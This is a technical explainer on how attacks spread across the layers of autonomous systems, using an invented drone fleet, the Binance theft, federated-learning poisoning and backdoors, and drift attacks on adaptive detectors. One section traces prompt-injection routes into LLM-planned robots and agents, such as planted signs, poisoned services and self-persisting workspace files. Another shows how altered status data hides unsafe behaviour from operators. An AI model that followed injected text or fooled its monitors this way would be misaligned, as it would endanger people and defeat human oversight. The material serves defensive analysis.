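A dependency graph shows these routes. Each part of the system, including the people, is a point, and an arrow from one part to another means that a problem in the first can cause a problem in the second. The team labels each arrow with what carries the threat and the condition under which it gets through.

A hazard and operability study (Hazop), a safety method, helps to find the links between layers. For each data flow, a team uses a list of guidewords, such as "late" or "missing", to ask how the flow could deviate and what would follow. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher add guidewords for malicious acts and put security and safety experts on the same team, since neither group alone can judge both how likely an attack is and what it would do to the vehicle.

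In a trial on a research vehicle, one entry in the hazard log traced a problem with the camera feed, caused by either a hardware fault or an attack, through a failure of the cruise control to an emergency stop. Stopping is a safety measure, but a vehicle that does it too often becomes a hazard. Another finding was that an attacker who sent false data to the planner that sets the speed could make the vehicle hit obstacles its laser scanner had already detected, or brake in the middle of a junction. The vehicle was not built to automotive standards, so a production car might do better.

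Here is a small part of the graph for the invented drone fleet.

| From | To | Carrier | The threat gets through if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signals | Position estimate | Data | The false shift is within the detector's tolerance |
| Position estimate | Planner | Data | The planner has no other source of position |
| Position estimate | Supervisor's screen | Data | The screen shows the drone where it reports itself to be |
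| Supervisor's screen | Supervisor | Trust | The supervisor has no other view of the drone |
| Supervisor | Planner | Commands | The supervisor redirects a drone that was on course |
| Planner | Flight over the school | Commands | The planned route crosses the real boundary |
| Flight over the school | Regulator | Trust | Somebody reports it and the regulator loses confidence |
| Regulator | All deliveries | Commands | The regulator grounds the fleet |

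The team then marks the entry points and the harms. Suppose the entry points are the satellite signals and the supervisor, who might receive a fraudulent call, and the harms are a flight over the school and the loss of all deliveries. Three paths lead to the flight over the school: one from the signals through the planner, one from the signals through the screen and the supervisor, and one that starts with the supervisor. Each can continue through the regulator to the loss of all deliveries, so this fragment contains six paths from an entry point to a harm.

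A full graph contains far more paths. Ten forks in a row with two branches each give 2^10 = 1,024 paths. Working backwards from the harms helps because the team then skips branches that don't lead to one. The team should also visit each part only once per path and deal with loops separately, or the search will never finish.

The conditions on the arrows rule out many of the remaining paths. If a route passes 30 metres from the school and the detector ignores only shifts of up to 10 metres, each arrow looks dangerous on its own, but the detector would catch any shift large enough to reach the school.

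*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, applies this approach more thoroughly. Its System Error Propagation Graph records how each attack introduces an error, what lets the error pass from module to module, and when it has a physical effect. Using the graph, the researchers reached eight findings about what limits such attacks in practice. They also found 12 overlooked ways to attack the connections between modules and confirmed several of them in proof-of-concept experiments. They tested whether language models could generate the analysis and saw potential for automating it.

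In the last step, which teams often skip, the team lists everything upstream that each safeguard relies on and compares the lists. The planner's rule against entering the school's airspace relies on the position estimate and the satellite signals. The supervisor relies on the screen, which depends on the same estimate and signals. One false signal can therefore defeat both safeguards, even though they look separate on an ordinary diagram.

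### Calculating the effect of a shared cause

Suppose an attacker sends a false signal to a drone in the fleet. Using invented numbers, say the drone accepts the false position with probability 0.5. If it does, the planner takes the drone into the forbidden area with probability 0.4. If that happens, the supervisor fails to notice in time with probability 0.2. The attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25.

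Now suppose the supervisor's screen shows the drone at the same false position. The drone is over the playground, but the screen shows it flying down the adjacent street. The supervisor sees almost no sign of the incursion, so the probability of missing it rises to 0.9, and the product becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The attack is 4.5 times as likely to succeed, even though the drone, the planner and the supervisor are just as good as before.

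The calculation depends on conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. If A is the drone accepting the false position, B is the planner entering the forbidden area, and C is the supervisor missing it, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The last term is easy to get wrong because the team may use the supervisor's overall miss rate instead of the rate for incursions caused by a false position. In a hypothetical record of 100 incursions, 90 were caused by wind or software faults while the screen showed the true position, and 10 were caused by false positions. The supervisor missed 11 of the 90 and 9 of the 10. The overall miss rate is 0.2, but the team needs the rate for false positions, which is 0.9.

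Analyzing each layer separately leads to this mistake. The receiver engineers report 0.5, the mission engineers report 0.4, and the team that trains the supervisor reports 0.2. Each figure is correct, but multiplying them to get 0.04 assumes they are independent. No single team is responsible for the dependence between them, so none of the reports include it.

The 0.4 also has to be interpreted carefully. If the engineers measured it by feeding the planner random false positions, it applies to an attacker who doesn't know where the school is, whereas an attacker who knows can choose the shift that sends the drone there. Dependence can occasionally help the defenders, since a shift large enough to carry the drone deep into the forbidden area is also easier to detect, but an attacker will try to avoid such shifts.

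These are also probabilities per attempt. If attempts were independent and the company never responded, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once when the screen is accurate (1 − 0.96^20), and about a 98% chance with the shared false position (1 − 0.82^20).

Attackers have deliberately created this kind of dependence. The classic example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. According to Bulusu's *SoK*, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators while it drove the centrifuges at destructive speeds. A monitor that received the same readings would also have missed the attack. Detecting it would have required a separate source of evidence, such as the machines' vibration.

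Adding a second copy of a safeguard doesn't necessarily remove the dependence. Tsai and colleagues note that duplicate sensors protect against random failures but not against an attacker who knows how to deceive that type of sensor. If two satellite receivers fail independently, each on 1 flight in 100, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10,000. But a false signal that fools one will very probably fool the other.

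### Amplification in loops

Multiplying along a path works when the path ends. In a loop, a disturbance returns and adds to itself, so its effect depends on the gain, g, which is its size after one trip around the loop divided by its size at the start.

Suppose each alert keeps the drone company's supervisor busy for long enough that other drones get into difficulties, which produces 0.8 further alerts on average. One false alert then leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total is

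1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g),

which for g = 0.8 is 1/0.2 = 5. To see why, call the total T. It consists of the original alert plus everything that follows from the next round, which is the same series scaled by g, so T = 1 + gT. An attacker who triggers four false alerts therefore gives the supervisor about 20 to deal with, as many as the whole fleet would produce in an hour at one alert per drone.

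The total is very sensitive to g. It is 2 when g is 0.5, 5 when g is 0.8, and 10 when g is 0.9. A team that estimates the gain as 0.8 when it is 0.9 will underestimate the total by half. If g reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the disturbance keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the supervisor grounding every drone. The gain may also rise with the load. A supervisor who is already behind will probably let more drones get into trouble, so a disturbance that would die out on a quiet day might grow out of control when the supervisor is busy.

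Many loops reduce disturbances instead. When wind pushes a drone left, its controller steers right, so the effect that returns around the loop has the opposite sign. With g = −0.8, the total is 1/1.8, or about 0.56 of the original disturbance. The team should record whether each loop reinforces or opposes a change. An attacker may be able to turn an opposing loop into a reinforcing one by delaying its signals, so that the controller keeps correcting for a gust that has already passed.

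### How a control engineer writes it down

Bulusu's *SoK* models the whole loop with three functions. The first gives the machine's next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where x is the true state, such as position and speed, u is the command to the motors, w is a disturbance such as wind, and k counts time steps. The measurement is y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)), where v is sensor noise. The controller chooses u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k)), where x̂ is the machine's estimate of its state and r is the instruction from above, such as the next point on the route. The true state never enters the controller directly, so anyone who can corrupt x̂ can influence what the machine does.

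Attacks then differ in which term they change. In the linear version of the model, a sensor attack adds a false amount δ to the measurement:

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k) + δ(k),

where C relates the state to what the sensor reads. A typical detector compares each measurement with the one it expected and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold τ. The review counts an attack as stealthy if it shifts that difference by no more than τ. This is slightly generous to the attacker, because ordinary noise comes on top of the shift and can push the total over the threshold. The attacker also has to know the machine well enough to predict its estimates, but Bloomfield and colleagues observe that anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it.

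An attack on commands adds a false amount to the command u. An attack can also change the machine's physics while leaving its measurements and commands untouched. Without wind and noise, a linear machine follows x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), and its controller corrects errors by choosing u = −Kx̂, where x̂ is its estimate of x. If the estimate is accurate, each step multiplies the error by A − BK. In a made-up example with a single number for each term, let A = 1.2 and BK = 0.5. The factor is 0.7, so an error of one metre shrinks to about 3 centimetres in ten steps. If an undeclared load changes A to 1.6, the factor becomes 1.1 and the same error grows to about 2.6 metres. The sensor readings are still accurate and the commands genuine, so a monitor that looks for false values may find nothing until the drone is already unstable.

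The review sorts disturbances by origin, by the layer where they first become visible, and by whether they corrupt values, upset timing or make the machine's model wrong. Three origins, six layers and three effects give 54 combinations. GPS spoofing, for example, is an adversarial corruption of values at the sensors. Research has concentrated on attacks like this and paid much less attention to timing. The classification helps find such gaps, but it assigns each disturbance to only one layer, so showing where the disturbance goes next still requires a graph.

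Errors can also change form as they move between layers. A small constant error in a gyroscope may grow with speed or acceleration once the software combines it with other readings. Safeguards can affect how faults spread. A robust controller may compensate for a failing sensor so well that nobody notices until the fault has spread, and a monitor that checks every command may delay the control loop it is supposed to protect. The review gives examples of these effects but doesn't measure how common they are.

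### Fooling the detector and fooling the car

A path on a graph shows only that a threat could pass from one layer to another. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues expect perception errors to spread, and say that combining sensors or optimising the vehicle's path can amplify them. But most studies of attacks on perception test only the detector and don't check what the vehicle does next.

For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often four object detectors found the sign at each distance, then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with software for tracking objects, planning and control. For every pairing of attack and detector, the car approached the sign ten times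 each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The car never ran the stop sign, even though the most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time and the average across the five pairings was about 45%.

This is because the car's tracking software remembers objects from one picture to the next, so the detector only has to find the sign often enough before the car needs to brake. At 30 mph, the braking distance was about 15 metres. One of the attacks succeeded mostly at distances where success didn't help the attacker, and a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of the pictures taken between 15 and 20 metres away.

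Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks at the distances that matter, and for how the car tracks and brakes. This raised the rate of violations by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since it had been zero. So the car was vulnerable, and the earlier attacks had failed because they were designed against the detector rather than the whole car.

The true violation rate may be above zero, since thirty runs without a violation are statistically compatible with a rate of almost 10%. The tests used one simulated setting in sunny weather, and one of the attacks hardly worked even on the detector it targeted, possibly because the researchers had a different version of that detector from the one the attack's designers had used. More seriously, the simulation dropped detections at random, independently for each picture. In reality, successive pictures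 look much alike, so a detector that misses the sign in one is probably more likely to miss it in the next. If a detector misses 71.2% of pictures independently, it will miss ten in a row only about 3% of the time. If the misses cluster, that figure could be much higher. As with the supervisor, the chance of a second failure depends on whether the first has occurred.

The result counts against the assumption that errors usually spread. Perception does feed planning directly, as Lopez Pellicer and colleagues say, but the same connection can dampen an error, depending on what lies along it. Yao and colleagues found the opposite outcome in drones flying in formation, where a shift too small for many detectors to pick up could push a neighbouring drone into an obstacle. The delivery company therefore can't treat a supplier's figure for how often an attack fools the camera as the probability that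 a drone crashes. It would have to test the whole drone, using attacks designed for the whole drone.

### Robots run by language models

Newer robots use a language model for planning, which creates some unusual routes for threats. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a design in which a ground robot sends its sensor data to a nearby server. The server combines this data with the operator's request and sends both to a language model in the cloud. The model returns a plan, and the server turns it into commands for the robot. The paper draws one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot, identifies six places where information crosses these boundaries, and traces three attacks from their entry into the system to the robot's movement.

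The shortest attack begins with a harmful instruction typed into the operator's interface. The interface checks the instruction's format but can't detect harmful intent. The server adds the instruction to the rest of the request, the model produces an unsafe plan, and the server passes the plan to the robot because it is correctly written. Nagaraja and colleagues present this as an attack tree with an AND gate, so the attack succeeds only if the attacker gets the instruction in, the model produces an unsafe plan, and the rest of the system fails to catch it. The third condition always holds in this design because no part between the operator and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. Once the instruction is in, only a refusal by the model can stop the attack, and the instruction is written to prevent that.

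In another attack, someone places a sign in view of a camera that watches the workspace. Software describes the scene in text, including the words on the sign, and passes the description to the language model along with the genuine instructions. The model can then treat the sign's words as an instruction and change the entire plan, whereas an ordinary image-recognition system might only mislabel the sign. The attack starts and ends in the system's surroundings and crosses protected boundaries five times along the way. An engineer who specialised only in cameras or only in language models would be unlikely to trace it.

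The remaining attack goes through an outside service that the language model queries while planning. The service might return a false notice that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in some zone. The exchange happens on the model provider's computers, so the robot's owners have no record of it. If they drew their graph from their own logs, it would lack the arrow from the service to the model.

The analysis also describes a problem like the one with the drone company's screen. An attacker who alters status messages on their way to the operator can hide the robot's unsafe behaviour, which removes the human safeguard without tampering with the robot itself. Because the design includes no tamper-proof records, investigators might later be unable to tell whether an accident began with the operator, the model, a sensor or the network.

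Nagaraja and colleagues didn't run these attacks on a physical robot and give no probabilities, but they base each attack on published experiments. For the shortest route, those experiments include attacks that made real robots move in harmful ways, so the evidence is quite good that this route works on some machines. For the other two, the experiments show that hidden instructions can take over a language model, and the paper infers the later steps from the design. A robot whose own controller blocked dangerous commands would stop all three attacks.

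An attack on a software agent can persist from one run to the next. Xu and Chen, whose four layers follow the order of an attack, work through a plausible case in OpenClaw, a framework for building agents. An attacker hides instructions in a file in the agent's workspace. The agent reads the file as part of its context and runs a command with details the attacker has chosen. The command writes more of the attacker's text into the workspace, where the agent will find it next time. If the task is scheduled, the agent then repeats it with no one watching.

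Xu and Chen constructed this case from OpenClaw's documentation, and nobody has reported it happening in full. Some steps in the chain also have more evidence than others. Of the 19 representative studies they compare, 13 concern the context an agent reads or the tools it uses, while only two concern stored state and two concern the wider ecosystem. Researchers have shown repeatedly that planted text can make an agent misuse a tool, but there is much less evidence on how often the damage lasts or spreads to other systems.

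### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that passed through people, an AI tool and stolen credentials. Binance's published account of the theft describes a real cross-layer attack in unusual detail, although Binance isn't an autonomous system in the way a drone fleet is.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets searched for a common developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report, explains that the attackers had advertised the copy so that it appeared above the real tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. These steps met the usual standards for dealing with an incident, but the attackers still knew what the engineer did and who his colleagues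 were.

In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes a message from a supposed project director and an interview with an invented HR employee, who shared a social media account full of personal photos to win the engineer's trust. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, also reports a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test to his work computer, and the test installed malware that his security software didn't recognise.

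On 20 October the attackers used his computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it took over the computers of two people on the wallet team. One was the engineer from June, whose new machine held a token, a digital credential that let its holder install software on the company's servers. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to install their own software, and ran a script against the service that authorises payments. Within four minutes, they had moved 233.46 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets. The Jerusalem Post reports that they were still taking other currencies almost four hours after the first theft.

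| Step | From | To | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Search advertisement | First wallet engineer's computer | Trust in a familiar tool |
| June to September | That computer | The attackers' choice of targets | Data about staff and their roles |
| September | Sham recruiters | Second engineer's computer | Trust in an employer |
| 20 October | Second engineer's computer | Two wallet engineers' computers | A shared resource, the AI tool |
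| 29 October | Stolen token | Payment service | Trust in a credential, then commands |
| 29 October | Payment service | Customers' funds | Commands |

The attack moved inwards from the wider world, through staff in the user layer, to the services in the operations layer. The harm then spread outwards to customers, whose losses Binance has promised to cover. Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

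It is less clear how much it mattered that the tool used AI. Binance's account shows that the tool connected one engineer's computer to two others, but not whether the attackers deceived a language model or used permissions the tool already had. A shared maintenance program with the same access might have worked just as well. Either way, the tool belongs on a dependency graph, with arrows to every machine it can change.

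The tool also meant that two separate checks could fail for the same reason. Suppose a company checks both that a request comes from a genuine engineer's computer and that it carries genuine credentials. Somebody who had stolen only a password would fail the first check. The Binance attackers had one wallet engineer's computer and another's credentials, so they would have passed both checks. The same AI tool had given them access to both engineers' machines.

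## Attacks that reach adaptation and learning

When Binance found the first infected computer, it replaced the machine and changed the engineer's credentials. Such repairs are less effective when an attack has changed how a system behaves, because the new behaviour can continue after the attacker has left. Adaptation is any change a system makes to its own behaviour, settings or structure while running. A drone adapts when it switches from satellite signals to its camera, and the fleet adapts with each nightly update of the navigation model.

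Freezing every setting would block these attacks but would also make the machine worse at its job. Bulusu's *SoK* gives the example of drones, which handle differently as their batteries drain and their loads change. But a system that keeps learning gives attackers more time to influence it. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about radios that use learned models to send a message's meaning instead of its exact bits. An attacker who poisons the models' training data can gradually change how the receiver interprets a message, even though every bit arrives correctly.

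### The MAPE-K loop

Engineers often describe adaptation with a loop called MAPE-K, which IBM researchers proposed in the early 2000s for computer systems that manage themselves. The loop repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), which all use a shared store of knowledge, the K, containing models, thresholds, rules and past results. MAPE-K changes how the loop of perception, cognition and decision flies the drone.

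The satellite position check that TAS-S built for a car is a small example. The software monitors the satellite position and its own estimate, analyses the difference between them, plans a change of source if the difference is too large, and executes the change by telling the program that combines the sensor data to ignore the satellites. The knowledge it uses includes the largest acceptable difference.

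| Step | Normal purpose | Effect of a false input |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect readings | The loop starts from a wrong description of the drone or its surroundings |
| Analyse | Decide whether something needs to change | The software reports a problem that doesn't exist, or misses a real one |
| Plan | Choose a change | The software chooses a remedy for the wrong problem |
| Execute | Make the change | The change stops halfway, or reaches only some of the parts |
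| Knowledge | Store what the other steps need | Every later round uses the false entry |

Adaptation can help an attacker even when each step works correctly. In the poster *RS-2B*, Saldiran, Cetin and Inalhan want control and navigation systems to adapt, while running, to attacks or "perceived" attacks, including uncertain surroundings and degraded performance. This is sensible because a drone that loses its position has to respond whatever the cause, but it also lets an attacker trigger the response by imitating an attack. For example, an attacker could paint a false landmark on a roof to mislead a drone's camera, then send a crude false satellite signal meant to be detected. The drone would detect the signal, switch to its camera and follow the landmark.

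The same applies to emergency landings. TAS-S developed a system that continually scans the ground with a laser scanner and a stereo camera, divides it into squares, rejects those that are too steep or rough, and picks the nearest one left. An attacker who can cause an emergency at a particular place can predict roughly where the drone will land. It could land on a school playground, which would pass the tests for slope and roughness. The landing system also uses much the same sensors as the backup navigation. This saves weight, but interference with the camera could affect both.

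False inputs to the loop can have three effects. They can cause a wrong adaptation, such as an unnecessary switch to the camera, which the drone can reverse once the false input stops. They can open a weakness that lasts only while the system reconfigures. They can also change what the system has learned, and that change remains until somebody finds and removes it. One false signal might do all three if the drone switches to its camera, flies for a few seconds without a confirmed position, and labels pictures for the nightly training with the wrong locations.

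### Weaknesses during reconfiguration

In *Towards Model Co-evolution Across Self-Adaptation Steps for Combined Safety and Security Analysis* (2023), Witte, Groner and colleagues argue that existing analyses pay too little attention to the intermediate steps of an adaptation. A system may be secure before and after a change but vulnerable during it.

Suppose switching a drone to camera navigation involves changing its position source, its map and its controller settings. Each can be old or new, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Engineers will test the all-old and all-new combinations, but may not test the six mixtures. If the drone makes the changes one at a time in a fixed order, it passes through only two of these mixtures, and the engineers can test both. If the order depends on which program finishes first, they have to consider all six.

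The weakness may be very brief. If the switch takes 3 seconds and happens once in eight hours of flying, a gust that arrives at a random time has about a 1 in 9,600 chance of hitting during it. But an attacker who can trigger the switch can choose when and where it happens, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres before the switch is complete.

Witte and colleagues outline a way to include these moments in an attack-fault tree, an attack tree that also includes accidental failures. They keep separate models of the system, its adaptation, its safety hazards and possible attacks, and transform these models together as the system adapts. Analysts can then evaluate the resulting tree in the usual way.

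In the drone's ordinary state, "lose position" might be an AND node, because both the satellite signal and the camera have to fail. Once the drone stops using satellites, the camera's failure is enough. If each source independently fails on 1 flight in 100, the chance of losing position rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A tree drawn for the ordinary state would show only the lower probability. Building a separate tree for each state presumably takes a lot of work, so a small company might do it only for state changes that an outsider can trigger.

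### Slow drift

Many detectors learn what is normal and raise an alarm when something departs from it. If they learn from the same readings they check, an attacker who alters those readings can change what the detectors treat as normal.

Suppose the drone company replaces its fixed 10-metre tolerance with a more sensitive detector. Each second, the detector measures x, the distance in metres between the satellite position and the camera's estimate. Some difference is normal, so the detector also keeps a baseline b, which starts at 0. It raises an alarm when x differs from b by more than a threshold τ. Otherwise, it updates the baseline to

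b' = (1 − α)b + αx,

where α sets how quickly it learns. Let α = 0.05 and τ = 2 metres.

A sudden false shift of 10 metres causes an alarm immediately, but a shift of exactly 2 metres does not, so an attacker who knows the settings can begin there. The baseline then moves to 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 metres, and the next false reading can be 2.1 metres. Each further reading moves the baseline by another ατ = 0.1 metres. After 100 readings, or less than two minutes, it has moved by 10 metres, and the next false reading can be 12 metres without causing an alarm. Although the new detector looked five times as sensitive as the old one, it lets the attacker push the drone further.

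Real readings contain noise, so the attacker would have to stay a little below the threshold. Halving the false difference to 1 metre doubles the length of the attack to 200 readings, which is still only a few minutes. Bulusu's *SoK* notes that even accidental sensor bias can build up unnoticed until a controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate, and that attackers have designed false readings to resemble expected noise.

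Lowering α slows the attack, but it also slows the detector's adjustment to genuine changes. At α = 0.005, moving the baseline by 10 metres takes 1,000 readings, or about 17 minutes. After a small genuine change, the baseline covers half the distance to the new value in about 14 readings when α is 0.05, but in about 138 when it is 0.005. If the drone saves its baseline between flights, the attacker can continue the attack on a later flight.

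A better defence is a second alarm that doesn't learn and sounds whenever a reading is more than, say, 3 metres from the original baseline. The attacker can still deceive the adaptive detector, but can't move the readings or the baseline beyond 3 metres without setting off the alarm. If the alarm checked only the baseline, false readings could reach 5 metres, because the adaptive detector allows readings up to 2 metres from the current baseline.

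The second, fixed alarm causes problems when the environment really changes. Suppose builders are putting up a tower beside a delivery route. As it rises, it reflects more of the satellite signals, and the normal difference grows to 4 metres over several weeks. The adaptive detector adjusts, but the fixed alarm sounds on every flight past the tower. Each alarm adds to the supervisor's work and may make the drone give up a usable satellite signal. If supervisors adapt by ignoring the alarm, they lose its protection.

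Someone will therefore have to reset the original baseline from time to time, which gives the attacker another opportunity. Each unjustified reset allows a further shift of 3 metres, so four allow 12 metres. The person approving a reset needs evidence beyond the two readings, such as a surveyed marker on the ground near the tower.

### Poisoning a shared model

The simplest way to combine what 20 drones have learned is to average their adjustments to a navigation model, a method called federated averaging. Suppose that, for one of the model's millions of numbers, 19 drones send an adjustment of 1 and a compromised drone sends 100. The mean is (19 × 1 + 100)/20 = 5.95, almost six times what the other drones sent. By sending −39 instead, the attacker could make the mean −1, moving the number in the opposite direction.

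Standard federated averaging also gives more weight to machines with more data. If the server accepts each drone's count of its own pictures without checking, the attacker can lie about that count too. If the honest drones report 1,000 pictures each and the compromised drone claims 19,000, the compromised drone gets half the total weight and the average rises to 50.5.

Taking the median greatly reduces the influence of one extreme value. With 19 ones and a single 100, the median is 1. The survey *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (2025) also describes the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. If the server discards two values from each end, it can remove the 100s sent by two attackers. With three attackers, one 100 remains among the 16 values left, and the mean rises to about 7.2.

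The median fails once half of the drones are compromised. In a fleet of 20, it is the midpoint of the tenth and eleventh values, so it stays at 1 with nine compromised drones, jumps to 50.5 with ten, and reaches 100 with eleven. Because the drones run identical software, one flaw could give an attacker all of them. If each drone instead had an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance of at least ten being compromised would be about 1 in 90 million.

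Defence is harder when honest participants send different updates. Suppose three drones have each learned to recognise a different landmark, and they send a server the adjustments (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the mean would keep a third of each adjustment, but taking the median of each position separately gives (0, 0, 0), so the shared model learns none of the landmarks.

An attacker can also move the median further when honest adjustments differ more. Suppose 19 honest adjustments are the whole numbers from −9 to 9, with a median of 0. Adding one large false value moves the median to 0.5. If the honest values were ten times closer together, the same attack would move it by only 0.05. Alharbi, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues warn in *Robust Federated Learning Method against Data and Model Poisoning Attacks* that attackers can get past both the median and Krum, a method that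 selects an update close to its neighbours, when honest updates vary enough. The delivery drones' updates would probably vary a lot, since some drones fly over brick terraces and others over a lake.

Some attackers plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only on particular inputs, such as a picture of a landing pad with a yellow square in the corner. The model can pass ordinary tests because the test pictures don't contain the square.

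### RAFL and its tests

TAS-S researchers designed *RAFL* (2023), short for Robust and Adaptive Federated Meta-Learning, to defend machines that learn from different surroundings. It combines two ways of finding suspicious models with a cautious way of averaging the rest. Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly to new conditions from a few examples. As Yu and Suri outline it in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Autonomous System*, each machine first trains on its own data in an inner loop and sends its model to a server. The server checks the models, combines them in an outer loop and sends back the result.

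In one rule-based check, the server ranks the machines from lowest to highest for each number in the model, then calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each machine's ranks. In a fleet of 20, the average rank is 10.5. A drone that always sends the largest value has an average of 20 and stands out. A drone that reverses the sign of every honest adjustment may rank last for one number and first for the next, so its average could still be 10.5. But its standard deviation would be 9.5, compared with about 5.8 for a drone whose ranks vary at random. Checking both measures, as RAFL does, helps catch both drones.

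The other check uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short description and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained mostly on legitimate models should reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. The network keeps learning while the system runs, which helps it follow genuine changes, but it could presumably drift like the drone's baseline if an attacker changed the models slowly enough.

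RAFL then combines the remaining models according to how similar they are to the mean model. If each drone in the earlier example has a weight of one divided by its distance from the mean of 5.95, the honest drones are 4.95 away and the attacker is 94.05 away, so the weighted average falls to about 1.27. This weighting rule is invented, but it shows how a server can limit the effect of a false update that its detectors have missed.

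In experiments that included a sign-flipping attack, RAFL was more accurate and efficient than other defences. It is also designed to handle honest machines that accidentally send poor models, which the drone company might see after a camera lens gets dirty. Most importantly, the company would have to test, with its own pictures, how many compromised drones RAFL could tolerate among its 20. It should also check that RAFL doesn't exclude the only drone that flies over the lake.

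There is less evidence for RAFL-style learning in drone navigation. Yuksek, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated meta learning for visual navigation in GPS-denied urban airspace*, trained models to estimate movement from pictures and showed that a model trained on recordings from a road vehicle could transfer to a drone flying low and slowly. They said that better position estimates would need more data, and left tests of attack detection to future work. Their results therefore don't support TAS-S's later statement that this framework can detect attacks by learning several models.

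Meta-learning also calls for caution. Chen, Babakniya and colleagues (2022) found that even a single backdoor attack on federated meta-learning could be very successful and survive further training, although one might expect a model that adapts easily to forget a backdoor after training on clean examples.

Another TAS-S team protected a shared model from altered pictures rather than from malicious machines. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, divided 14,000 runway images among five simulated participants. Each participant trained on both clean pictures and versions altered by an attack algorithm. On 103 real landing pictures, the average error was 26.3% without an attack and 29.0% across seven attack algorithms. On synthetic pictures, it rose from 19.5% to 21.4%.

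These increases are small, but Li and colleagues used the same algorithm to alter the training and test pictures, so the results don't show how well the model would handle an unfamiliar attack. The server also used ordinary averaging weighted by the amount of data, so a participant that deliberately sent a false update would face none of RAFL's checks.

### Newer work on robust aggregation

Defences have often looked better in the papers that introduced them than in later comparisons. *BackFed* (2025) tested 10 attacks and 21 defences on three standard image collections. Several popular attacks and defences did worse than earlier work had reported. Some defences greatly reduced the model's accuracy or took much longer than ordinary averaging. Preparing a malicious update often took so much computing that attackers risked missing the server's deadline for the round.

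*BackFed* recommends a low server learning rate, so the server applies only a fraction of each combined update to the shared model. With a rate of 0.1, the false average of 5.95 would change the model by 0.595, but an honest update of 1 would change it by only 0.1. The company therefore faces the same compromise as when it chose α for the drift detector.

The other recommendation is to keep a large pool of machines and select only a few in each round. If the server chose 5 of the 20 drones each night, a compromised drone would take part on only one night in four, but it would have more influence on those nights. For example, the mean of four 1s and a single 100 is 20.8. A fleet of thousands could follow this advice more easily than a fleet of 20.

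Methods that compare machines with one another usually need an honest majority. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) introduces FLANDERS, a filter that instead compares each machine with its own past. The server uses earlier models to forecast the model each machine will send next, then removes models that differ too much from the forecast. In experiments where machines held different kinds of data, adding the filter made existing ways of combining updates more robust, even when malicious machines far outnumbered honest ones. It would probably work less well against a drone that was compromised before its first update, because the server would have no honest history for that drone.

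Privacy measures can interfere with all these checks. Secure aggregation encrypts individual updates because they may reveal what a drone photographed, but this also makes it hard for the server to compare them. The survey describes BREA (Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation), which is designed to provide both privacy and protection by combining secure aggregation with a verifiable search for outliers. In another approach, the machines check one another's updates before the server combines them, though they presumably have to reveal something to their neighbours.

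### Agents that change themselves

Software agents can learn without having their language models retrained, by saving notes for later tasks, writing new tools, or changing the instructions that organise their work. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that meet three conditions: some measure of success guides their changes, the changes last beyond one session, and the agent decides when and what to change without approval for each step. An agent that simply records every conversation doesn't qualify, because nothing guides what it keeps.

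Lin and colleagues divide such agents into five modules: the "brain" (the language model), cognitive resources (prompts, memories and examples), execution (tools), self-design (the agent's structure and the rules by which it changes), and the collective (a group of agents that learn from one another). Each module passes through a repeating cycle of five stages. Roughly, the agent starts from its current state (bootstrap), suggests a change (propose), tests it (evaluate), saves it (commit) and uses it (serve).

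This gives 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. Lin and colleagues rate 17 as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, and 7 as high, meaning that existing defences are insufficient. Only one has even a partial remedy. The ratings describe the state of defences and don't measure how likely an attack is in each combination. A travel company could still use the matrix to find stages it has overlooked. For example, it might check the web pages its agent reads but not the notes the agent saves afterwards.

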